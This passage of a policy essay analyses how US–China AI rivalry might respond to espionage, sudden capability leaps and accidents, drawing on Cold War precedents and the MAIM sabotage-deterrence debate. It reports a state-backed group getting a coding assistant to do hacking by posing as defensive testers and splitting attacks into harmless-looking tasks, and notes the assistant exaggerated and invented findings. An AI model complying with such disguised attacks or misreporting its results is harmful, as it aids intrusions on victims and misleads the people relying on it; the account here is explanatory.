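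Under the agreement, captains must follow the international rules for avoiding collisions, signal their intentions and keep clear when they shadow each other. They may not simulate attacks by pointing guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. Each navy gives notice of exercises that could endanger others, and officers meet every year to review complaints. Neither country had to give up a ship or stay out of any part of the open sea.

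Serious incidents became less common afterwards. During the Arab–Israeli war of October 1973, large American and Soviet fleets watched each other at close range in the Mediterranean and mostly kept to the rules. The annual meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, although Washington broke off many other contacts. The meetings were technical, attracted little publicity and were run by the two navies, so cancelling them would have made a poor public protest.

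The agreement came five years after the worst collisions, and it followed a long series of frightening but mostly bloodless encounters rather than one dramatic crisis. By the late 1960s, the Soviet navy was sailing far from home, so both sides had crews at risk and both gained from safer conduct. US–China encounters are less balanced because most of them take place near China. Beijing wants American surveillance there to stop, and rules that make it safer also make it easier to continue. The two countries adopted voluntary rules for these encounters in 2014, but the rules didn't prevent the later intercepts.

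The same imbalance would affect any agreement on AI spying. As long as American companies have the best models, a promise not to copy each other's work would mostly restrict China. A promise not to launch AI-run cyberattacks on hospitals or nuclear command systems would be closer to the 1972 agreement, since both countries have these to protect and neither would have to give up its position in the AI race.

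### Hackers who used an American model

In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to try to break into about 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It succeeded in a handful of cases. The group's operators pretended to work for cybersecurity firms running defensive tests and split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. The AI did 80–90% of the tactical work, and humans approved the main steps, such as which data to take. The AI also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the operators had to check its results.

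Anthropic banned the accounts, warned the victims and improved its detection. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO called to testify on Chinese AI cyberattack* (2025), the House Homeland Security Committee asked the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to appear at a hearing on 17 December. In its letter, the committee (2025) placed the campaign in a broader inquiry into how AI, quantum computing and cloud services were changing state-sponsored hacking.

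The disclosure did not interrupt relations between the two presidents. Trump and Xi had agreed a trade truce in South Korea on 30 October, two weeks before the disclosure, and they spoke by phone eleven days after it. In December, the *Financial Times* reported that Washington, to protect the truce, had shelved sanctions on China's main civilian spy agency over a different hacking campaign against telephone companies. If that report is right, détente can make a government more tolerant of spying, at least while it wants something else from its rival.

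### Copied answers and smuggled chips

The September 2026 advisory on distillation was more specific than most public accusations of spying. According to an Associated Press report, the US agencies said that Chinese developers had been extracting capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* noted that Beijing spoke of self-reliance and did not answer the allegations against particular companies or the technical account of how they had routed their requests. China's denial gave the US agencies nothing to check, but it let both governments move on without settling the dispute.

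Policy hardly changed in those weeks because an advisory warns companies about a threat but imposes no penalty. The accusation also did not stop the September summit or the plan for an incident channel, which CBS News covered in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

US officials are investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer, sent chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

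The Commerce Department issued its new rule within days of Huang's resignation. Exporters now need a licence to send chips to any data centre in the world that will supply a significant amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China. Data centres already supplying such customers have 90 days to get one, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, although companies based in the United States are exempt if they report their shipments.

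The scandal probably sped up a rule that was already planned, and it may have widened it. Fuchs's confession had a similar effect on the hydrogen bomb. The *Wall Street Journal*, quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026), called the rule "long-awaited" but also a sign of the scandal's influence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, says people in the industry had expected some of the changes but not others. The official announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release, although the bureau belongs to the Commerce Department.

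China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted but also called for consultation, according to *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that the two had not discussed the spying allegations, AsiaOne reported. Trade officials had also held the first meeting of a new bilateral board by video on 13 November, at the height of the scandal, according to Ng.

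The affair has since become mainly a dispute within Washington. Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that he now believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, which he had long denied. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that he learned of the government's investigation of Megaspeed in 2024 and that Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that the committee authorised a subpoena for the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, in case he does not appear on 17 December. A Justice Department official said there was no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

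Nvidia has responded with a chief compliance officer, a board committee on export controls and software that helps detect smuggled chips, according to *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026). Huang told senators that some customers and countries might refuse the software.

None of the three AI cases was a crisis in the strict sense, because neither government seems to have expected fighting. They are also so recent that China could still retaliate over the chip rule, and the presidents have not yet held their December meeting in Miami. So far, the exposed spying and smuggling have not disrupted the talks, and the smuggling has led to tighter controls on technology. The military incidents, by contrast, usually stopped talks and had less immediate effect on trade.

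### Why spying rarely leads to war

Both governments spy, and each expects the other to. A US president who called the theft of secrets an act of war would also be condemning the work of American agencies. Spying usually doesn't kill anyone, and an attack can't get a secret back, so a war over stolen secrets would do enormous harm and bring only the satisfaction of retaliating.

Better security and tighter controls are much easier to adopt, and the victim can do so without the rival's agreement. They also tend to have supporters already. McMahon wanted a hydrogen bomb before Fuchs's spying became known, and members of Congress had spent years calling for tougher chip controls before the Nvidia affair. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the new rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying it closed loopholes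 that China had exploited "for years". A scandal makes it embarrassing to oppose these people, even when it reveals little new about which policy is best.

This also explains why the effects last. A suspended meeting can resume after the next summit, but a law or an export rule stays in force until someone repeals it, and a politician who does so may look soft on spies. Over several scandals, the two governments could keep restoring their channels while technology controls tightened, which would ease tensions over safety but intensify competition in everything else.

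### If spies stole a decisive model

A stolen AI model would be useful much sooner than the atomic secrets Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union. Soviet engineers had his detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945 but still needed four years to produce the material and build one. Anyone with a model's weights, enough suitable chips and competent engineers could run the model within days or weeks. The victim would have far less time to respond by building something better, as China's theft in the scenario *AI 2027* illustrates.

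Force could also achieve more than it can after ordinary spying, since sabotage could temporarily keep China from using the stolen weights. But the Americans would have to find the buildings that held them. If China had spread copies across many sites, an attack would only delay it, and Washington would have started a conflict for little gain.

The Fuchs case is a reason to doubt the first estimate of what the thieves have gained. American officials feared that he had given away the hydrogen bomb, but much of what he knew about it was wrong. A stolen AI model would work, but China might lack the chips to run many copies or the research tools that the model's developers use to improve it. Officials in Washington would struggle to see these limits in the first week. When they can't measure a loss, they have an incentive to assume the worst, because no adviser wants to be blamed for playing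 it down.

Chips would matter more after a theft, because they would determine how many copies of the stolen model China could run. Washington would probably close any remaining gaps in its export rules quickly, as it did with rented chips in November. New chip controls would very likely follow within a month of a publicly confirmed theft. Open American sabotage would remain unlikely, though considerably more likely than after the theft of anything else.

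The White House might also keep the theft secret, as Moscow did with the U-2 flights, and retaliate covertly. That would spare both leaders a public confrontation. But if the retaliation were a fire in a data centre, Chinese officials might not connect it with a theft nobody had mentioned, and could take it for the start of an attack. A private message through the new AI channel could prevent that mistake, provided neither government had already suspended the channel in protest.

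## What follows when a rival makes a sudden leap in capability?

China could also catch up without stealing anything, by building a model far better than American officials had thought possible. Those officials would then worry more about what China could do next than about what it had done. A state that expects its rival to become permanently stronger may decide that it can get more by acting now than by waiting.

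### Why a promise of restraint may fail

The rising state could promise not to exploit its new power, but its rival would have little reason to believe it. No court can make a great power keep a promise, so the promise would last only as long as the state wanted to keep it. The political scientist James Fearon called this a commitment problem in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995).

A simplified version of Fearon's argument fits in one line. Suppose two states are dividing something they both value, and one of them is about to become weaker. The declining state does better by fighting now if

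*p* − *c* > *n* + (1 − *n*)*s*

Here *p* is the declining state's chance of winning a war today, and *c* is the cost of that war as a share of everything at stake. *n* is the share of the total value that comes before the balance of power shifts, and *s* is the share the declining state can expect after that. The right-hand side is generous because it assumes the rival concedes everything until the shift.

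Suppose the prize is worth 100 points, 10 of which are available before the shift. The declining state has a 50% chance of winning a war today, and the war would cost it 15 points, so fighting now is worth 35. After the shift, its chance of winning drops to 20%. A war would then be worth only 5 points, so the rival never needs to offer it more than 5% of the remaining 90 points, or 4.5. Waiting is therefore worth 14.5 points, compared with 35 for fighting now, so the state attacks.

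If the rival would also lose 15 points by fighting, both sides would do better with any lasting split that gave the declining state between 35 and 65 points. The rival could sincerely offer 40. But once it was stronger, it could cut the offer to 5, and the declining state would have to accept.

With different numbers, the state would do better to wait. If its chance of winning fell only to 45%, waiting would be worth 37 points, slightly more than war. If war did 60 points of damage instead of 15, as it easily might between nuclear powers, fighting would be worth minus 10, and the state would wait even if it expected to get nothing after the shift. Sabotage may only postpone the shift, since the victim can rebuild, but it is tempting because it looks less damaging than war.

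In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, considers how the United States might make a binding promise before it gained a decisive lead. It could train its most powerful AI never to help overthrow a foreign government, and to block any attempt to build a successor without the same rule. Delaney doubts that Washington would bind itself in this way. Beijing would also need a way to check that the AI actually had the rule.

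### A bomb four years early

In July 1949, American intelligence analysts thought the Soviet Union would most probably test its first atomic bomb in mid-1953. The Soviets tested it on 29 August 1949, and an American weather plane collected radioactive debris from the explosion a few days later.

The United States had well over a hundred atomic bombs, and the Soviet Union had almost none. If a commitment problem ever favoured an early attack, it was then, and some Americans publicly argued for one. In a speech in August 1950, the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, suggested that the country should be willing to start a war to secure peace. The administration disowned the speech, and the Air Force suspended the head of its war college for similar remarks. NSC 68, a secret strategy paper of April 1950, had already rejected a preventive war on the grounds that atomic bombing alone would probably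 not make Moscow surrender or keep Soviet troops out of Western Europe, and that most Americans would find such an attack repugnant.

Truman decided to pursue the hydrogen bomb, although in October 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers had unanimously opposed an all-out effort to build it. Two of them, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted him to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop the weapon. They thought other states could detect a violation, because nobody could perfect such a bomb without testing it. But by the time the United States detected a test, it would already have been behind.

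The Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov later wrote that Stalin would have taken American restraint on the hydrogen bomb for a trick or a sign of stupidity. Sakharov had been working on such a bomb since 1948, more than a year before the first Soviet atomic test surprised Washington. Each government correctly assumed that the other would go ahead, so the 1949 test sped up the race.

### A satellite and a pause in testing

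The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. The launch surprised the American public more than the government, since Moscow had announced its plans for a satellite and had tested an intercontinental missile in August. But millions of people now understood that a rocket that could put a satellite into orbit could probably also carry a warhead to the United States.

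The American response to Sputnik was large and mostly competitive. In 1958, Washington set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency to fund military technology and NASA to run civilian space flight, and Congress authorised about $1 billion for education, especially science and languages. In December 1957, NATO agreed to station American medium-range missiles in Europe. These included the Jupiters sent to Turkey, which became part of the far more dangerous Cuban missile crisis in 1962, when Khrushchev demanded that Kennedy remove them.

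Yet within thirteen months of Sputnik, the United States and the Soviet Union had both stopped testing nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union announced a halt in March 1958, just after finishing a series of tests. In August, Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year once talks on a test ban began. The talks opened on 31 October. The Soviets tested twice more in the first days of November, and then neither country tested again until September 1961.

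Sputnik was probably not the main cause. Public fear of fallout was already growing, and the Soviet Union had proposed a halt of two or three years in June 1957, four months before the launch. But Sputnik did have an indirect effect, because it led Eisenhower to appoint a full-time science adviser, James Killian, and to bring an advisory committee of scientists into the White House. Until then, much of his technical advice on testing had come from opponents of a ban. In the spring of 1958, Killian's committee told him a ban would benefit the United States. Sputnik made it easier for these scientists to be heard, but their argument depended on the United States being ahead in warheads, not on a feeling that it had fallen behind.

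A forecaster who looked only at what followed Sputnik within about a year would record it as both a spur to the race and a step towards détente, but it contributed much more to the race.

### DeepSeek and Mythos

On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's then-best reasoning model and that anyone could download. A week later, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day. Investors had noticed DeepSeek's statement that it spent less than $6 million on the main training run of the earlier model R1 was based on. That figure left out research, failed experiments and the cost of buying the chips. Trump called the release a "wake-up call" for American industry, though he also said that cheaper AI would be a good thing.

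Some Americans concluded from R1 that chip controls had failed, because a Chinese company had nearly caught up despite them. Dario Amodei of Anthropic replied that DeepSeek's low costs were roughly in line with the existing trend, and that the controls now mattered more. Several federal agencies and states banned DeepSeek's app from official devices. In April, the Commerce Department began requiring a licence to export the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits on sales to China. In July, the government reversed course and said it would grant licences, a decision that the commerce secretary linked to a trade deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets.

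The most visible restriction, on sales of the H20 chip, came three months after R1's release and lasted about three months. American officials had been considering limits on the H20 before DeepSeek was widely known outside the industry, so R1 can at most have strengthened their case. R1 also led to no new agreement on AI between the two governments. It was not a crisis, since neither side expected fighting, and it reduced an American lead without ending it.

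The next surprise came from the American side in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Citing a leap in the model's hacking ability, Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. The research group Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of trend, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. In June, Anthropic released a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards.

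Beijing's clearest known reaction was to keep talking to Washington. Xi received Trump in May, and according to CNAS, the two leaders discussed AI and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. They had planned to meet anyway, so this does not show that Mythos pushed Beijing towards cooperation. But it suggests that seven months of unexpected progress in one dangerous skill was not enough to make China's leaders break off contact. It is harder to tell how much the model alarmed them in private.

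One reason for the calm may be that Chinese experts do not expect a sudden defeat. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* says that, according to most reports, they expect a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. The essay appears to have been written shortly before Mythos, so it can't show whether that model changed their views.

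### The beliefs that make an attack likelier

A preventive attack is much less common than a new agency or a chip rule, but it would do far more damage. In a RAND working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) judge the probability of a war over AGI to be low in absolute terms. They also find that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one.

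This reverses the usual story, in which a desperate China attacks because it is about to lose. One possible reason, based on the inequality above, is that a state that already has AGI might expect to win with fewer losses, while a state that fears a rival's AGI would be attacking from a weaker position, over a technology that may not work. If Burdette and Demelash are right, forecasters should give more thought to the possibility that the United States attacks China as China catches up.

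Clark (2025) quotes the framework's four variables in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders. The size and speed of the expected shift in power affect *s*, the share that a declining state can hope for later. The effectiveness and the cost of an attack correspond roughly to *p* and *c*. The fourth variable is whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, including coercive demands once the rival has grown stronger. A leader who expects the rival to be fairly generous has less reason to attack, even if the shift in power is large.

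The risk is greatest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth, decisive military advantages and a durable lead for whoever gets it first. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe a milder version of this in a RAND exercise, where players who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response. Persuading officials that AGI will transform the world could make an attack more likely, as Clark points out, but letting AGI surprise them is hardly safer.

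*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives several reasons to doubt that either power would attack. Officials may dismiss superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme. Bombing data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. But the paper adds that leaders might still take the risk, as Kennedy did over Cuba, especially if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself.

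The history of nuclear programmes supports their doubts. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. None of the three countries had nuclear weapons. The United States considered attacking China's programme before the first Chinese test in 1964, and the Soviet Union considered it in 1969, but neither attacked. China's arsenal, still small in 1969, now has hundreds of warheads, and no state has ever bombed the weapons programme of a country that could retaliate on that scale.

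### A proposal to deter by sabotage

Some strategists want to turn the temptation to attack into a source of stability. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls its proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, and Eric Schmidt used to run Google. The paper argues that any great power would sabotage a rival's attempt to build superintelligence before it succeeded, and that if every country knew this, none would try.

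The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* explains why a country would feel threatened by a rival building superintelligence. The rival could use it to undermine other countries' security, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. The threatened country might sabotage the project, starting with covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run and escalating to physical attacks on data centres.

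Despite the name, MAIM works differently from mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither side could attack without suffering devastating retaliation. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, compares MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The attack comes before the weapon exists, so MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation, and it can deter even if the victim never finds out who attacked. The paper's main red line is fully autonomous AI research, in which a large fleet of AI systems designs its own successors without human help.

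In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney questioned whether one country could gain a decisive lead when the United States and China were only months apart, and argued that sabotage lacked the reliable retaliation and clear attribution of nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that automated research could turn a lead of months into an enormous one, and that MAIM does not depend on retaliation or attribution. Their reply on attribution is only partly convincing. Untraceable sabotage may still slow a programme, but a victim that blames an ordinary fault learns nothing about the attacker's red line, and one that blames the wrong country may retaliate against a bystander.

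Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raise another objection in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. They ask why a state would stop voluntarily when stopping would leave it about as badly off as being sabotaged. It loses its programme either way, so it may as well race and hope to get away with it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the racing state would also have to pay to protect its data centres, and that it would reveal hostile intentions by refusing to negotiate. Rehman and colleagues are probably right if the only alternative to racing is a complete halt. Their objection is weaker if both countries can keep building slowly under inspection, because a state that was sabotaged for racing would then lose a programme it could otherwise have kept.

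Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, reaches a gloomier result with a simple model in which the two countries play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game where each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. Mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but both choose sabotage. Real governments deal with each other repeatedly, and the prospect of later punishment can deter betrayal. That deterrent weakens if one side expects to become permanently dominant, since there may be no later round. The last months of a race to AGI could therefore resemble Root's single round more than the years before them do.

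Delaney later broke the argument for MAIM into three steps and put a probability on each, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur:

| Step | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States builds superintelligence | About 70% |
| Given that, China's sabotage delays American AI by at least six months | About 60% |
| Given both, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | About 60% |
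| All three | About 25% |

Delaney estimates a 25% chance that the threat of sabotage works roughly as MAIM predicts. The other 75% includes outcomes where China never attacks, or where it attacks and the United States escalates. On Delaney's figures, the chance that China sabotages American AI and Washington does not back down is about 17% (70% × 60% × 40%). That includes cases where Washington accepts the damage and keeps racing, so it is not the chance of a nuclear war. The estimates are one researcher's judgement, and Delaney gives no time frame for them. Delaney also notes that the steps affect each other, because China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to hit back hard.

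### Building to survive an attack

Mazarr accepts that the danger is real but thinks MAIM would make it worse. Neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence on the rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war, and leaders would have no obvious threshold for deciding when to strike. Each side would watch the other with "an intensity verging on paranoia". Mazarr also thinks MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to win by striking first.

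Mazarr instead proposes that both governments promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, improve their intelligence, avoid falling far behind and make their societies harder to damage. Promises also face a commitment problem, as he partly concedes, so his proposal relies mainly on resilience, through hidden or dispersed data centres, spare capacity and much better cybersecurity. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly proposes that the United States prepare to ride out the arrival of AGI, whatever course it takes, rather than try to win the race or slow it. The United States would do this by making its AI industry more resilient and developing defences against an adversary's AI-enabled weapons.

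The two camps disagree most sharply about how well to protect a data centre. Mazarr wants strong protection so that an attack would fail. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against any hardening that a rival might read as a drastic escalation, and Delaney adds that anyone who favours MAIM should prefer weaker cybersecurity, so that rivals can see what is happening and stop it without missiles. Strong protection lowers an attacker's chance of success, but it takes years to build, and during construction the rival can see that its chance to act is disappearing. Hardening might therefore raise the risk of an attack before lowering it, so the safest time to do it is well before either side thinks it is close to AGI.

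Mazarr's case also depends on superintelligence arriving through many small steps, unevenly across fields, so that no single moment offers total dominance. If AI research speeds itself up as fast as Hendrycks and Khoja expect, a resilient country could survive an attack on its data centres and still suddenly find itself too far behind to catch up.

### A fast race or a long fog

In the collection by Perry World House and RAND, Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about the effects of a faster race. Kreps, a political scientist, argues that the greatest danger is a long period when everyone expects AGI but nobody knows how close their rival is. Progress in AI is harder to measure than a missile stockpile because it is hidden in code, data and private computing clusters. States that cannot tell defensive preparations from offensive ones tend to assume the worst. Kreps compares this with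 the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty helped to produce crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She argues that a faster and more open race would shorten the dangerous period, and that AGI could then help leaders predict how a rival would interpret a sanction or a blockade.

Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, thinks a sudden leap would be dangerous because of its speed. Competing companies already cut corners. For instance, they give outside testers days or weeks with a new model, whereas developers used to hold models back for months. The superpowers had years to develop nuclear deterrence and ways of talking to each other, but the balance in AI could change within weeks. Brundage fears a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides escalate before any human understands what is happening. A government might also strike first if it believed, rightly or wrongly, that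 a rival's AI was about to disable its nuclear weapons.

Kreps and Brundage disagree partly about dates. Kreps expected full AGI in 15 to 30 years, which would mean a very long period of uncertainty. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. Progress since they wrote in 2025 has been much closer to Brundage's timetable, so deliberately speeding up the race would now remove less uncertainty than Kreps hoped and leave even less time for safety work.

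Openness is the more valuable half of Kreps's proposal, but it solves only the problem of poor information. Fearon's 1995 article treats the inability to make credible promises as a separate cause of war. Better information would calm American officials who had overestimated a Chinese model. But if Chinese researchers really had automated their own work and were pulling further ahead, the officials would learn that their worst fear was true and how little time they had left to act.

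In the same collection, Fearon doubts that AGI would shift power so completely. A country could protect its nuclear weapons with decoys, random movements and systems cut off from outside networks, and no attacker could rehearse a disarming strike under real conditions. So even a state with a huge lead in AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. This is probably the best reason to expect restraint after a sudden leap in capability, but it applies only if the government that has fallen behind believes its weapons would still get through. Karl Mueller, another contributor, warns that fear of a disarming strike could prompt an attack even if such a strike were technically impossible.

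## Would a serious AI accident bring rivals together?

A serious accident might make both governments afraid of AI itself, whereas spying, military clashes and sudden leaps in capability make each more afraid of the other. Some people who work on AI doubt that anything less than an accident will produce an agreement. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said in late 2025 that the head of a leading AI company had told him governments would not regulate AI until a disaster occurred on the scale of the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident.

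Paul Christiano, who helped to develop the training of AI from human feedback, had already written in a 2019 essay, *What Failure Looks Like*, that people might be unable to "muster up a response until we have a clear warning shot". They might know in general that AI systems were gaining too much influence, but nobody could measure the danger and reducing it would be expensive. Christiano was not counting on a warning, however, because if engineers fixed every small failure promptly, there might never be a medium-sized one.

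According to *Preparing for a warning shot*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, other early writers on AI safety often assumed that things would seem fine until shortly before humans lost control. The essay finds this less plausible now that AI's abilities have proved so uneven, but says almost nobody is planning what to do after a warning, especially an ambiguous one.

### The pandemic as a practice run

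Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, saw little hope that a disaster would restrain AI companies, because he thought governments had already failed an easier test. In early 2021 he advised people worried about AI to work on pandemic policy as practice. One obvious target was gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Even a pandemic that killed tens of millions of people did not get it banned, and by his account campaigners had achieved "approximately nothing". *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (Soares, 2022) points out that this research is often publicly funded and has no large industry behind it, whereas AI companies have enormous economic forces on their side.

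Several readers thought he had given up too soon. One wrote that campaigners outside his circle normally allow six to ten years for a major reform. Another listed times when governments had acted strongly, including after the attacks of 11 September 2001, against the Y2K computer bug and through the Nunn–Lugar programme, under which the United States paid to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. That reader thought governments respond better when the harm is sudden, the decision-makers feel personally at risk and somebody already has a plan.

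These examples show that governments can act, but only Nunn–Lugar involved former enemies working together, and it began as the Soviet Union was collapsing. The American response to the 2001 attacks included two wars.

In May 2025 Trump ordered an end to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China and other "countries of concern", and a pause in funding it at home until officials had written a new policy. The order came more than five years after the Covid-19 pandemic began and was partly a measure against China. By then the two governments had spent years blaming each other. Trump had called it the "Chinese virus", and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman had suggested that the US Army took the virus to Wuhan. When members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, China supported it and the United States, which was leaving the organisation,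 took no part.

COVID-19 is the closest thing to a shared disaster that the US and China have had in recent years, and it made their relations worse. Scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about whether it began with a laboratory accident, and that uncertainty has made it easier for each side to accuse the other.

### Five months after Chernobyl

Chernobyl is the best evidence for the view that a serious accident would bring rivals together. Reactor 4 exploded on 26 April 1986 during a safety test. The Soviet government announced nothing until 28 April, after workers at a nuclear plant in Sweden had detected the fallout. Gorbachev did not speak about it on television until 14 May, when he called for an international system of early warning and assistance, run through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

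Government experts drafted two conventions that summer, and the IAEA's members adopted them on 26 September, five months after the explosion. The first requires a country to give notice of a nuclear accident whose radiation might significantly affect another country. The second sets out how countries can request and offer help. The United States and the Soviet Union signed both on the day they opened for signature.

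The drafters could work fast because the IAEA had published voluntary guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985. The conventions also required little. Neither made countries close reactors or change their design, and the last reactor at Chernobyl ran until December 2000. Countries do not have to give notice of accidents with nuclear weapons, although the nuclear powers said they would report those voluntarily. A binding convention on the safety of nuclear power plants followed only in 1994, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. Plant operators acted sooner, meeting in Moscow in 1989 to found the World Association of Nuclear Operators, whose members review each other's plants.

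Chernobyl's effect on Gorbachev may have mattered more than the conventions. In his television speech he compared the accident with the far greater disaster of a nuclear war. He also extended a Soviet pause in nuclear testing, which Washington declined to join. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the head of the Soviet general staff, recalled that nuclear danger had seemed abstract until the accident made it concrete. Gorbachev was also furious at how much officials had hidden from him. That September the Soviet Union agreed to let foreign inspectors observe military activities on its territory, which it had refused to do for decades.

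It is hard to say how much of this Chernobyl caused. Gorbachev had proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons in January 1986, three months before the explosion, and he already wanted to cut military spending. The accident probably gave him arguments he was already looking for against his own generals. Under a leader like Leonid Brezhnev, the same explosion might have produced little beyond the two conventions.

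### Nine years after Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, but the actual yield was 15 because they had misjudged how one form of lithium in the fuel would behave. Fallout landed on inhabited atolls and on the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, a Japanese tuna boat outside the announced danger zone. All 23 crew members fell ill, and the radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September.

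After the accident, a petition against hydrogen bombs that began in a Tokyo district collected more than 30 million signatures. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing within five weeks. Yet the nuclear powers carried out more tests in 1962 than in any other year, and the superpowers signed no treaty limiting tests until August 1963, after they had also been through the Cuban missile crisis.

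Part of the explanation is that Castle Bravo was also a success as a weapons test. It showed that a bomb small enough for an aircraft to carry could be far more powerful than its designers had hoped. The test left American officials with a safety problem and a better weapon, and it gave Soviet officials a stronger reason to finish their own, which they tested in November 1955. An AI accident could easily reveal both a danger and a useful capability. A model that escaped its developer's control and broke into well-defended networks would frighten people, but it would also show military planners what such a model could do.

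| | Chernobyl | Castle Bravo |
|---|---|---|
| Time to the first treaty | Five months | Nine years and five months, with a pause in testing from 1958 to 1961 |
| Main source of pressure | Neighbouring countries and an embarrassed Soviet leader | Public campaigns, scientists and governments outside the two blocs |
| Scope | Civil nuclear accidents that could affect other countries | Tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in outer space |
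| What it limited | Nothing; it created duties to warn and a way to get help | Where countries could test, but not how many weapons they built |

Governments agreed quickly to share warnings after the 1986 accident but were slow to accept limits after the 1954 one. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, especially as the leaders of 1986 were more willing to cooperate than those of 1954. The type of technology probably mattered too, because both superpowers thought they might need better bombs, while neither saw power stations as a way to win the Cold War. Advanced AI is both a commercial product and a potential weapon. A duty to report AI accidents would resemble the 1986 conventions, while a limit on training more powerful models would be much closer to a test ban.

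### How people misread a near miss

Serious accidents often follow smaller ones that people took too lightly. In 1983, tests at the Ignalina nuclear plant in Lithuania showed that lowering the control rods into a Chernobyl-type reactor could briefly increase its power. Nothing went wrong at Ignalina, and the designers still had not corrected the fault at Chernobyl in 1986, when it contributed to the explosion.

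Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley studied this habit in a 2008 article on near misses. They asked students and NASA staff to judge the manager of an unmanned space mission. In one version the mission succeeded, in another it failed because of a problem the manager had not dealt with, and in a third the same problem arose but luck saved the mission. People rated the lucky manager almost as highly as the successful one, and much more highly than the one whose mission failed, though all three managers had made the same decisions.

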